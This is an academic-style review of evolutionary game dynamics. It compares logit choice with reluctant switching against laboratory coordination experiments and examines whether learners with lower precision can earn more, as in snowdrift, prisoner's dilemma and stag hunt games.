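Several laboratories have recorded every player's choices in games with many rounds. Researchers can use these records to check three claims separately: most choices are best responses, people depart from the best response less often when doing so lowers their payoff more, and people keep their current strategy more often than logit choice predicts. Only the first two claims would be true of precise logit players. All three would be true of tempered players, but they would never leave the best strategy for a worse one.

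### Two populations with the same path

A population's path may not reveal whether its members are noisy or reluctant. Suppose the first of two strategies has a payoff advantage of 2 − 4x, where x is the share of players using it, so play settles at one half. One population follows logit choice with a precision of 1. When x is below one half, it changes at the rate L(gap) − x, where L(gap) = 1/(1 + e^(−gap)) is the probability of picking the better strategy. In a tempered population, the rate is (1 − x)Q(gap). The two rates are equal at every state if

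Q(gap) = (4L(gap) − 2 + gap) / (2 + gap)

This Q meets the usual conditions for a switching function. It is zero when the gap is zero and rises to 0.88 at a gap of 2, the largest gap in this game. By symmetry, it also works when x is above one half.

| Share on first strategy | Payoff gap | Speed in both populations | Logit revisers who leave the worse strategy | Logit revisers who leave the better one | Tempered revisers who leave the worse strategy | Tempered revisers who leave the better one |
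|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.73 | 83% | 17% | 81% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 69% | 31% | 56% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 60% | 40% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0 (tie) | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The two populations follow the same path from every starting point. *Testability of evolutionary game dynamics models based on experimental economics data* (2016) tests models against the speed and rotation of a population's movement, but even a perfect measurement of speed at every state would not distinguish these two populations. A second game with all payoffs doubled would help a little, because if both populations kept their rules, their speeds at x = 0.4 would be 0.29 and 0.33. Records of individual choices would distinguish them immediately, because at x = 0.5 half of the logit revisers switch and none of the tempered ones do.

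### Estimating a rule from individual choices

Comparing decisions made at the same payoff gap shows whether players' previous strategy affects how often they choose the better one. For logit players, it has no effect. In the example, tempered players who already use the better strategy always keep it, while those using the worse one switch 33 per cent of the time at a gap of 0.4 and 81 per cent of the time at a gap of 1.6. The difference between the two groups therefore shrinks as the gap grows.

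Logit players who revise only half the time also seem reluctant to switch. At a payoff gap of 0.4, they choose the better strategy 80 per cent of the time if they already use it and 30 per cent of the time if they do not. At a gap of 1.6, the figures are 92 and 42 per cent. The difference is 50 percentage points at both gaps, whereas payoff-dependent reluctance would make it vary with the gap, so a researcher can distinguish the two by comparing small gaps with large ones.

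To estimate a rule's parameters, researchers usually use maximum likelihood:

1. Record the payoffs that the player faced at each decision, and her choice.
2. Calculate the probability that the rule gives to that choice for a particular value of the parameter, such as the precision λ.
3. Multiply these probabilities over all decisions.
4. Repeat for other values, and keep the one with the highest product.

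Suppose players deviate from the best response in 18 of 100 decisions when deviating loses 1, and in 5 of 100 when it loses 3. Under logit choice, the first group of decisions gives λ = ln(82/18), or 1.52, and the second gives ln(95/5)/3, or 0.98. The best single value is about 1.16, which predicts 24 deviations in the first group and 3 in the second. Logit choice with one λ fits neither group, because these players make mistakes that lose 3 too often compared with mistakes that lose 1. Researchers can always estimate λ, so they also need to check whether the curve fits.

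Step 1 assumes that the researcher knows which payoffs the player had in mind. *Statistical inference in evolutionary dynamics* (Sawa and Wu, 2023) models people who have different preferences and use statistical inference to decide what to do. If real players do this, a best response to a wrong estimate will look like a mistake to the researcher. The coordination experiments below reduce this problem by showing players the choices that determined their payoffs in the previous round.

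The choice of game also matters, because an experiment can distinguish learning rules only when they predict different choices. Different rules more often predict the same choice in pure coordination games, so *Learning in network games* (2018) uses an anti-coordination game with four strategies.

### More than nine best responses in ten

*An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) reports a coordination experiment in which two groups had opposite preferences. In the first of three versions, group A had eleven players and group B had nine, and each player chose action a or b. A player's payoff grew with the share of the other nineteen who chose the same action. If everyone chose a, players in A earned 57 points and players in B earned 33. If everyone chose b, they earned 43 and 67 respectively. The other two versions had different group sizes and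 payoffs.

Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, seated twenty people at a time in a ring, each linked to four others. A player chose red or blue and earned one unit for every neighbour with the same colour. She also earned a bonus of 1 or 3 units, depending on the session, for choosing the colour assigned to her type.

In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* (Hwang, Lim and colleagues, 2018), two populations of ten players chose among five contracts. Each round, the computer randomly paired each player with one from the other population, and a pair earned something only if both had chosen the same contract. Contracts that were better for one side were worse for the other.

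| | Lim and Neary | Mäs and Helbing | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 240 in 12 sessions | 260 in 13 sessions | 100 in 5 sessions |
| Rounds | 200 | 150 | 200 |
| Feedback on the last round | number choosing each action | the four neighbours' choices | the other population's choices |
| Did players know others' payoffs? | yes | no | no |
| Best responses to the last round | 92.4% | 96% | over 90% |

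The first claim therefore holds in all three laboratories, but the percentages make best response look like a better explanation of people's choices than it is. Once everybody has settled on the same action, repeating it is a best response, but people would also repeat it out of habit or by copying others. Mäs and Helbing also withheld the information people would need to imitate successful players, so their experiment could hardly have found much imitation. In a stag hunt on networks, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, found that people did not use pure best reply, and their simulations matched the laboratory results only when they used the rule people actually followed.

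A small error rate can also change the outcome. With twenty players, an error rate of 4 per cent means nearly one deviation per round. With the bonus of 1, if all players start on their assigned colours, a player's best response changes as soon as one neighbour of her own type changes colour. Exact best response predicts that both colours will persist, but in all three groups one colour soon took over. With the bonus of 3, one neighbour's change is not enough to change a player's best response, and in all three groups both colours persisted for the whole session. Logit choice correctly predicted both outcomes.

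### Do costly deviations happen less often?

Mäs and Helbing estimated a precision of 1.5 per payoff unit. In their game, choosing the wrong colour loses a player 1, 3, 5 or 7 units, so the fitted rule gives mistake rates of 18 per cent at a loss of 1, 1.1 per cent at 3 and 0.06 per cent at 5. In *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) analysed the deviations in the same experiments and also found that people deviated less often when they lost more by doing so. Deviation rates also differed between individuals and varied with recent payoffs in a way that suggests trial and error.

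Hwang and colleagues found the same tendency in all five of their sessions, but it was weaker. An additional loss of 100 tokens lowered the odds of a deviation by between 27 and 45 per cent. If the round counted towards a player's earnings, 100 tokens were worth about 33 Hong Kong dollars, or a little over 4 US dollars. In the ring experiment, an additional loss of 2 Swiss francs lowered the odds by 78 per cent. The difference may be partly due to method, since Hwang and colleagues compared each person only with herself and allowed for a trend over time.

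Lim and Neary disagree with the logit account. They regressed deviations on the payoffs of the best response and the alternative. Logit choice implies that people deviate less when the best response pays more, and more when the alternative pays more. In the pooled data, they found the effect of the best-response payoff but not that of the alternative's payoff. In none of the twelve sessions did both estimates clearly have the signs that logit choice requires. The effect of the best-response payoff comes mainly from the third version of the game and is not significant in the other two.

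This evidence against logit choice is weaker than it looks, because the game ties the two payoffs together. For a player in group A in the first version, the payoff of b is always 43 minus about three quarters of the payoff of a, so when a is her best response, its payoff cannot rise without the payoff of b falling. A regression can separate the effects of the two payoffs only by comparing different groups or different best responses, which also differ in other ways. Because the payoffs are so closely linked, errors in their estimated effects tend to go in the same direction, and in eleven of the twelve sessions the two estimates had the same sign. A fall in deviations as the best response pays more could therefore also be a response to the loss from deviating. Hwang and colleagues, two of whom ran the earlier experiment, later cited it as evidence that deviations depend on payoffs.

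When everybody has settled on the same contract, the other contracts pay nothing, so a player who deviates loses everything she earns. If players who earn more deviate less, the reason could be that they have more to lose or that they are satisfied, as in Bergin and Lipman's example. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding twenty points to every payoff, including the zeros. The loss from deviating would stay the same, so logit players would behave as before, while players who experiment less when satisfied would deviate less often.

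### Deviations with a purpose

In the contract game, people mostly deviated toward contracts that favored them, whereas logit choice treats deviations as accidents that are more likely when they lose less payoff. Hwang and colleagues call a deviation intentional if the player demands a contract that, if both sides agreed to it, would pay her more than the contract that is her best response. Of 1,012 deviations, 844 were intentional. Because the game had five contracts, the researchers could compare this share with the one expected if players deviated to each alternative equally often.

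| Population and best response | Rate of deviation | Intentional share, observed | Intentional share, if all alternatives were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population, contract 2 | 11% | 94% | 75% |
| First population, contract 3 | 11% | 94% | 50% |
| First population, contract 4 | 2% | 30% | 25% |
| Second population, contract 2 | 3% | 55% | 25% |
| Second population, contract 3 | 3% | 41% | 50% |
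| Second population, contract 4 | 11% | 97% | 75% |

Higher numbers are better for the first population and worse for the second. The payoff players lose by deviating cannot explain the direction in which they deviate, because near a settled contract all the alternatives yield almost nothing, whether they ask for more or for less. The third and fifth rows are exceptions. In both, the intentional share did not differ significantly from the expected one, and players rarely deviated.

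The direction of deviations affects what theory predicts for the very long run. Hwang and colleagues prove that if deviations are intentional and cost-sensitive, the population spends most of its time at the contract that pays both sides equally. If they are intentional but not cost-sensitive, it spends most of its time at Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two payoffs. In the laboratory, three sessions settled on the Nash contract, one on the equal contract and one on a different contract. These results cannot test the predictions directly, because leaving a contract usually requires at least six of the ten members of one population to deviate at once. At a deviation rate of 10 per cent, this happens less than once in 6,000 rounds.

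Lim and Neary also found directed deviations. In their first version, when a was the best response, players in A deviated 2 per cent of the time and players in B, who preferred b, 21 per cent of the time. With two actions, however, the effect of direction is hard to separate from the effect of the payoff loss. If everyone chooses a, a player in A loses 57 points by deviating and a player in B only 33, so logit choice also predicts more deviations in B. Some participants did say in exit surveys that they had deviated to show others they were unhappy with the current outcome.

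People also depart from best response when they can see that it will fail. In a second study, Mäs and Helbing linked each player only to players of the other type. If all players start with their assigned colours, nobody matches a neighbour, so everyone's best response is to change. After they all change, they still match nobody, and the cycle repeats forever. This is overshooting caused by simultaneous revision. With the bonus of 1, logit choice at a precision of 1.5 also predicts that the cycle lasts for the whole session.

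The alternation did not last in any of the seven groups. With the bonus of 1, the payoff gap during the alternation was at least 3, so the logit rule gives a probability of about 99 per cent or more that a player switches. With the bonus of 3, the gap was only 1 in every other round, and the probability in those rounds is about 82 per cent. Logit choice therefore predicts that the alternation breaks down in the groups with the bonus of 3, but players coordinated on one colour much faster than that. Mäs and Helbing expected people to notice the pattern and stop following best response. Reluctance to switch could also have ended the alternation. With the bonus of 1, however, people would have had to be reluctant even at gaps of 3 and 5, the largest in that version, where the tempered rule makes switching most likely.

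### Do people stay put?

In Lim and Neary's experiment, players who had just deviated from best response did so again 53, 46 and 56 per cent of the time in the three versions of the game. Players who had just played a best response deviated 3 to 4 per cent of the time. With two actions, repeating a deviation usually means keeping the same action. Identical logit players who face the same payoffs would deviate equally often after a deviation and after a best response.

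In the second version of Lim and Neary's experiment, players deviated from the best response 45.6 per cent of the time after a deviation and 3.2 per cent of the time after a best response. This looks like reluctance to switch, but a few stubborn people could produce it too. If three players in a hundred deviated 90 per cent of the time and the rest 3 per cent, and nobody's choice depended on her previous one, the two figures would be 45 and 3.3 per cent. With eighty people playing, two or three stubborn players would be enough. Lim and Neary's regression controls for a player's group but not for differences between individuals.

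Such differences between individuals are common. Mäs and Helbing describe a player who kept choosing the colour of her type when the other colour was the best response. In the two sessions of Hwang and colleagues in which players could revise in only half the rounds, 13 of 40 people either always or never deviated from the best response, and nearly all of the 13 must have never deviated. Mäs and Nax also found differences between individuals, but their deviations were little clustered in time, which conflicts with a strong tendency to repeat them.

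Reluctance alone cannot explain the switching either, because purely reluctant players never leave a strict equilibrium. In every session, Lim and Neary's groups reached and left more than one equilibrium, and they moved between the regions around the equilibria 5 to 27 times. For a group to leave, someone had to choose the worse action first, as people also did in the attacker-defender game.

A researcher could measure reluctance by looking at the rounds just after the best response changes. A reluctant player keeps the old action for a while, longer if the gain from switching is small, and then switches permanently. A stubborn player stays with her favourite action or keeps going back to it. A logit player usually switches at once but may switch back by chance. Very few rounds in a coordination experiment come just after such a change, so most of the data are of little use for measuring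 reluctance.

In Lim and Neary's experiment, some apparent reluctance to switch could be slowness, because after the first ten rounds people had ten seconds per decision and kept their previous action if they did not answer in time. Hwang and colleagues used the same kind of time limit but randomly chose who could revise in each round, so they at least knew who had a revision opportunity. Without that knowledge, an estimate of Q mixes reluctance with missed opportunities.

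### Why the laboratories disagree

Information may partly explain why the studies disagree about repeated deviations. Lim and Neary's participants knew both groups' payoffs and saw the totals for the whole population, so a player could deviate several times in the hope that others who shared her interest would follow. Mäs and Helbing's participants did not know their neighbours' payoffs or the shape of the network, so they had less reason to deviate repeatedly. Information also changed behaviour in pilot sessions for the contract game, where players could see the other side's payoffs. All three groups settled on the equal contract within a few rounds, although these sessions also presented the payoffs differently.

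A player loses little by trying another action if they can undo it in the next round. In a six-player network-formation experiment, Carrillo and Gaduh, in *The Strategic Formation of Networks*, found mostly myopically rational choices, with more deviations when actions were reversible. All three coordination experiments let people reverse their choices, so their deviation rates probably overstate how often people would try alternatives when choices are harder to reverse, as with a pension plan.

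Deviations became rarer with experience in two of the experiments. Lim and Neary found a correlation of −0.71 between the round number and the share of deviations. In the contract game, the odds of a deviation fell by between 40 and 90 per cent over 100 rounds. A model with constant precision will therefore underestimate noise early in a session and overestimate it later. Mistakes that reduce payoffs only slightly are also more common early on, before people have coordinated, so in a regression that ignores time, learning can look like a response to payoffs.

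Recent work suggests that precision also depends on which other games people play. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, found that people coordinate more often when their games' payoffs come from a narrower distribution. They attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to cognitive noise, which arises because people use limited mental resources efficiently. Their experiment does not estimate a revision rule, but it gives a reason why a precision estimated in one laboratory may not hold in another, even for the same game.

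Some variation in people's choices may be deliberate rather than error. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeatedly gave people the same pairs of lotteries and found that they kept varying their choices. Conflicts between salient features of the lotteries explained this variation, while task difficulty and cognitive load did not. If some players in games also vary their choices deliberately, an estimated precision reflects both how carefully people choose and how much they want to vary, and raising the stakes will not necessarily make their choices more consistent.

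## Whether more rational learners earn more

The last two studies look for the sources of imprecise choice within the individual, in limited mental resources or a deliberate wish to vary. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, instead examine whether imprecision could be useful against other players, by letting precision itself evolve. In some games precision rises without limit, as one would expect, since a player who can tell better strategies from worse ones should earn more. In others, the less precise of two players earns more, and evolution stops at a moderate precision.

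### Two players who revise in turn

Two players repeatedly choose between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). They each earn 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, she earns −B and the defector earns 1 − A. So A is what a player gains by matching a cooperator instead of defecting, and B is what she gains by matching a defector instead of cooperating. Either can be negative.

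The main example is a snowdrift game, with A = −0.5 and B = −0.1. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each can shovel or wait. If both shovel, each earns 1. If only one shovels, the shoveler earns 0.1 and the other driver earns 1.5. If neither shovels, both earn nothing. Each driver earns more by doing the opposite of the other, as in Hawk-Dove.

Couto et al. (2022), in *Introspection dynamics*, had introduced the short-run process:

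1. In each round, chance picks one of the two players.
2. She compares her current payoff with what the other action would earn if her co-player did not change.
3. She switches with the Fermi probability, which with only two actions amounts to logit choice with precision λ.

The player copies nobody. A reviser whose co-player cooperates ends up cooperating with odds of exp(Aλ) to 1. If the co-player defects, she ends up defecting with odds of exp(Bλ) to 1. When both players have the same precision, the moves between any two outcomes balance if the long-run frequencies of CC, CD, DC and DD are in the proportions

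exp(Aλ) : 1 : 1 : exp(Bλ)

In the snowdrift game at λ = 5, these numbers are 0.08, 1, 1 and 0.61. Both drivers therefore shovel in 3.1 per cent of rounds, and each of the two outcomes with a single shoveller occurs in 37.2 per cent. The first driver's moves provide a check. When both shovel, she stops in 92.4 per cent of her revisions, and when only the other driver shovels, she starts in 7.6 per cent. The flows between these two outcomes are 0.031 × 0.924 and 0.372 × 0.076, which balance at about 0.028.

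Exactly one driver shovels in 74 per cent of rounds at λ = 5 and in 90 per cent at λ = 15. The two outcomes in which only one driver shovels are the game's pure-strategy Nash equilibria, so more precise pairs play an equilibrium more often.

### When the players differ

When players differ in precision, the simple proportions no longer hold, and the frequencies come from solving four balance equations. The table gives average payoffs per round calculated this way. The stag hunt row illustrates the case of a player who tosses a coin (λ = 0).

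| Game and the two precisions | Both low | Low against high | High against low | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 2 and 5 | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Snowdrift, 5 and 15 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Snowdrift, 2 and 16 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Stag hunt, 0 and 10 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earns 1.4 and a lone cooperator −0.5. Defecting always earns more than cooperating, and a more precise player (one with a higher λ) defects more often. A player with λ = 5 therefore earns more than one with λ = 2 would, whatever the co-player's precision. But two players with λ = 5 earn only 0.07 each, compared with 0.26 each for two players with λ = 2.

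In the snowdrift game, a player with precision λ = 5 earns 0.86 against a co-player with λ = 15, who earns 0.52. Each player earns more with the lower precision, whichever of the two her co-player has, but two players with λ = 15 would earn more than two with λ = 5. Choosing between these precisions is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which the lower precision corresponds to defection.

Whether more rational learners earn more depends on the precisions being compared. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026), the published version of the study, compares precisions of 2 and 16 in the same game. When the players' precisions differ, the less precise player still earns more than her opponent. But neither precision is always best, because each player does better with the one her opponent doesn't have.

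### How the other player comes to adapt

A player who shovels alone earns 0.1 instead of nothing, so she has little reason to continue. The player with λ = 5 stops in 38 per cent of her revisions, while the more precise player, with λ = 15, stops in only 18 per cent. When neither shovels, the precise player starts again in 82 per cent of her revisions and the other in 62 per cent. The precise player therefore shovels alone in 54 per cent of rounds, and the imprecise one in 30 per cent.

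Imprecision also has a disadvantage. When the imprecise player is the one who waits, she sometimes starts shovelling by mistake, and the precise player almost always responds by stopping. This mistake lowers her payoff by 0.5, and it happens in 8 per cent of her revisions at λ = 5 and 27 per cent at λ = 2. Moderate precision works best because it makes small mistakes common and large ones rare.

Couto and colleagues find that precision stops rising at a finite value in all the snowdrift games where B is above A, and in a second group where B is below A − 1. In both groups, a player loses less by abandoning the equilibrium she likes less than by abandoning the one she prefers. When B is between A − 1 and A, she loses more by abandoning the one she likes less, and precision rises without limit. The Hawk-Dove game from Santa Cruz and Düsseldorf belongs to the first group, since a Hawk loses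 twice as much from a mistake there as a Dove does.

The 2025 version of the study suggests that erratic learning may act as a commitment device. If so, it is a poor one, because someone who never shovelled would earn about 1.23 against a co-player with λ = 15, well above 0.86. But two people who never shovelled would earn nothing, while two imprecise players still reach an equilibrium in most rounds.

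Reluctance to switch does not give the same advantage. A tempered player never makes a switch that lowers her payoff by 0.1, so once exactly one of two tempered players shovels, neither switches again. Reluctance matters only before that point. If neither shovels at first, the more reluctant player benefits because the other is likely to start shoveling first, but if both shovel at first, she loses out because the other is likely to stop first. A player can repeatedly escape the worse equilibrium only by making moves that lower her payoff.

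### Letting precision evolve

Couto and colleagues model the long run by letting players inherit their precision, λ. They simulate 10,000 players who all start with λ = 0. Two players at a time compete to reproduce, and the one who earned more in matches against three others is more likely to win. One offspring in 200 differs slightly from its parent in precision. For very large populations, they calculate whether a rare newcomer with a different precision earns more against the residents than the residents earn against one another.

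Precision always rises at first. In the prisoner's dilemma above it keeps rising, and average payoffs fall as defection spreads. In the snowdrift game it stops rising at about 5.58, where newcomers who are slightly more or less precise do no better than the residents.

In the snowdrift game, evolution leads players to a precision of 5.58, where the formula for equal precision gives each of them a payoff of 0.63. They would earn more by tossing coins (0.65), and highly precise players earn close to 0.80 on average. Small steps don't lead to 0.80, because beyond 5.58 each further increase in precision would lower the payoff of the player who made it.

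A stag hunt can split a population into more and less rational learners. In one example, two people who hunt stag earn 1 each, and someone who hunts stag alone loses 0.8. Someone who hunts hare earns 0.9 if the other hunts stag and nothing otherwise. Precision rises to about 3.01, where newcomers with either higher or lower precision do better than the residents. One group then evolves towards random choice and the other towards best response.

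The last row of the table shows why both groups can survive. Two precise players get stuck hunting hare and earn almost nothing. A coin-tosser hunts the stag half the time and often leads a precise partner to do the same, so both earn more. Each type earns more against the other type than that type earns against itself. In a population of only these two types, both would earn about 0.23 when some 58 per cent were coin-tossers. At the point where the split begins, everyone earns 0.10. Couto and colleagues find this branching only in stag hunts where hunting hare is risk dominant. Where hunting stag is risk dominant, precise players already reach the better equilibrium, and precision rises without limit.

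*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) models two players who don't know the payoffs and become more likely to repeat actions that have paid well. When hunting stag together pays four times as much as hunting hare, the fastest learners end up on stag half the time, and learners a tenth as fast do so about 90 per cent of the time. Deliberately adding errors also helps, most of all when players err in 20 to 30 per cent of rounds. The pair benefits, but neither player gains at the other's expense.

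Precision does not always keep rising in the prisoner's dilemma either, the exceptions being games in which defecting against a cooperator pays only slightly more than cooperating. Suppose it pays 1.05 instead of 1, and a lone cooperator loses 0.4. A co-player with λ = 5 then cooperates 44 per cent of the time with someone who always cooperates, and 12 per cent with someone who always defects. The cooperator earns 0.21 per round and the defector 0.13. An imprecise co-player often fails to distinguish between actions with similar payoffs, so cooperating some of the time can be worth the small loss.

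In a few games, precision can stop at a finite level even though cooperation is always better for both players. The endpoint in these games depends on where the population starts, and populations that begin with high precision become ever more precise.

### Pairs, long matches and free thinking

The population in this model is large, but players learn in pairs. Each player faces one opponent for many rounds, and that opponent adapts to her in particular. In the population games of the earlier sections, no single player can make the others adapt, so at a steady state a logit player's average payoff never falls as her own precision increases. It rises at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs under her choice probabilities.

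Suppose a large population plays the snowdrift game with a new random partner each time, and everyone has precision λ = 5. At the logit equilibrium, 36 per cent shovel. Shovellers earn 0.42, those who wait earn 0.54, and the average is 0.50. A newcomer with λ = 15 waits more often and earns 0.52, so imprecision is no longer an advantage. If everyone becomes more precise, however, the average payoff falls towards 0.25, its value at the Nash equilibrium.

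It is unclear how many opponents it takes to remove the advantage. Couto and colleagues also study three-player public goods games and find the same three patterns: precision rises forever, precision stops rising, or the population splits. Three players are still a small group, in which one person's behaviour matters to the others. *Perceptual Rationality* (2025) cautions that earlier findings of unstable rationality in two-person games may not carry over to games with many players.

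The model also assumes that a match lasts long enough for the average frequencies to settle before precision changes. This is plausible in the snowdrift example, where even the player with λ = 15 leaves the equilibrium that is worse for her in 18 per cent of her revisions. It is harder to accept in the stag hunt, where a player with λ = 10 whose partner hunts hare switches to stag about once in 3,000 revisions. In a short match, the pair's first actions would matter more than their precision.

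The model has no payoff penalty for thinking. This strengthens the result, because precision stops rising without one, but it also makes the cases of unlimited growth unrealistic. In the prisoner's dilemma, one more unit of precision is worth about 0.015 per round to the player who acquires it when both players have λ = 5, and about 0.0016 when both have λ = 10. A penalty of 0.005 per unit would stop the growth somewhere between λ = 5 and λ = 10. Finite precision in real players is therefore not evidence that they gain a strategic advantage from it, since a small penalty for the effort of attention would also limit precision.

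The choice of learning rule matters less. Couto and colleagues repeat the analysis with four other rules, including a noisy form of fictitious play and two kinds of reinforcement learning. Every rule gives a finite endpoint in some games, mostly those with more than one equilibrium, but the games differ from rule to rule.

### Earlier models on lattices

Two earlier studies let noise evolve among players who imitate their neighbours. In *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov, 2009), each player sits on a grid and plays with her four nearest neighbours. She always cooperates or always defects until she copies a neighbour's strategy. She also has her own noise level, K = 1/λ. When she compares herself with a neighbour, she may copy the neighbour's strategy, noise level, or both, each with the Fermi probability.

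As long as cooperators and defectors both survive, a single noise level eventually takes over the population. It is close to the level at which cooperation is most common, so selection brings the average payoff close to its maximum, unlike in the snowdrift game of Couto and colleagues. This happens because cooperators on a grid survive in clusters whose members support one another, and noise affects how the edges of the clusters move.

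The arrangement of neighbours also affects which noise level wins. *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* (Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó, 2009) compares a square grid with a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that touch at their corners. A defector earns b from each cooperating neighbour, while a cooperator earns 1. With b = 1.1 and rare random changes of strategy, a noise level of about 0.25, or a precision of 4, wins on the square grid. On the kagome lattice, the lowest available noise level wins if b is above about 1.18. At b = 1.1, either a level near zero or one at 0.21 can win, and the level at 0.21 wins if the full range of noise levels is present at the start.

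Couto and colleagues object that strategies and noise change at the same speed in these models. That is true of the main simulations, but Szolnoki and colleagues also slowed one of the two and found that the same noise level still won, though after a different length of time. A stronger objection is that a player on the lattice can take over a neighbour's noise level at any moment, so a precise and an imprecise player never face each other long enough to show which would earn more.
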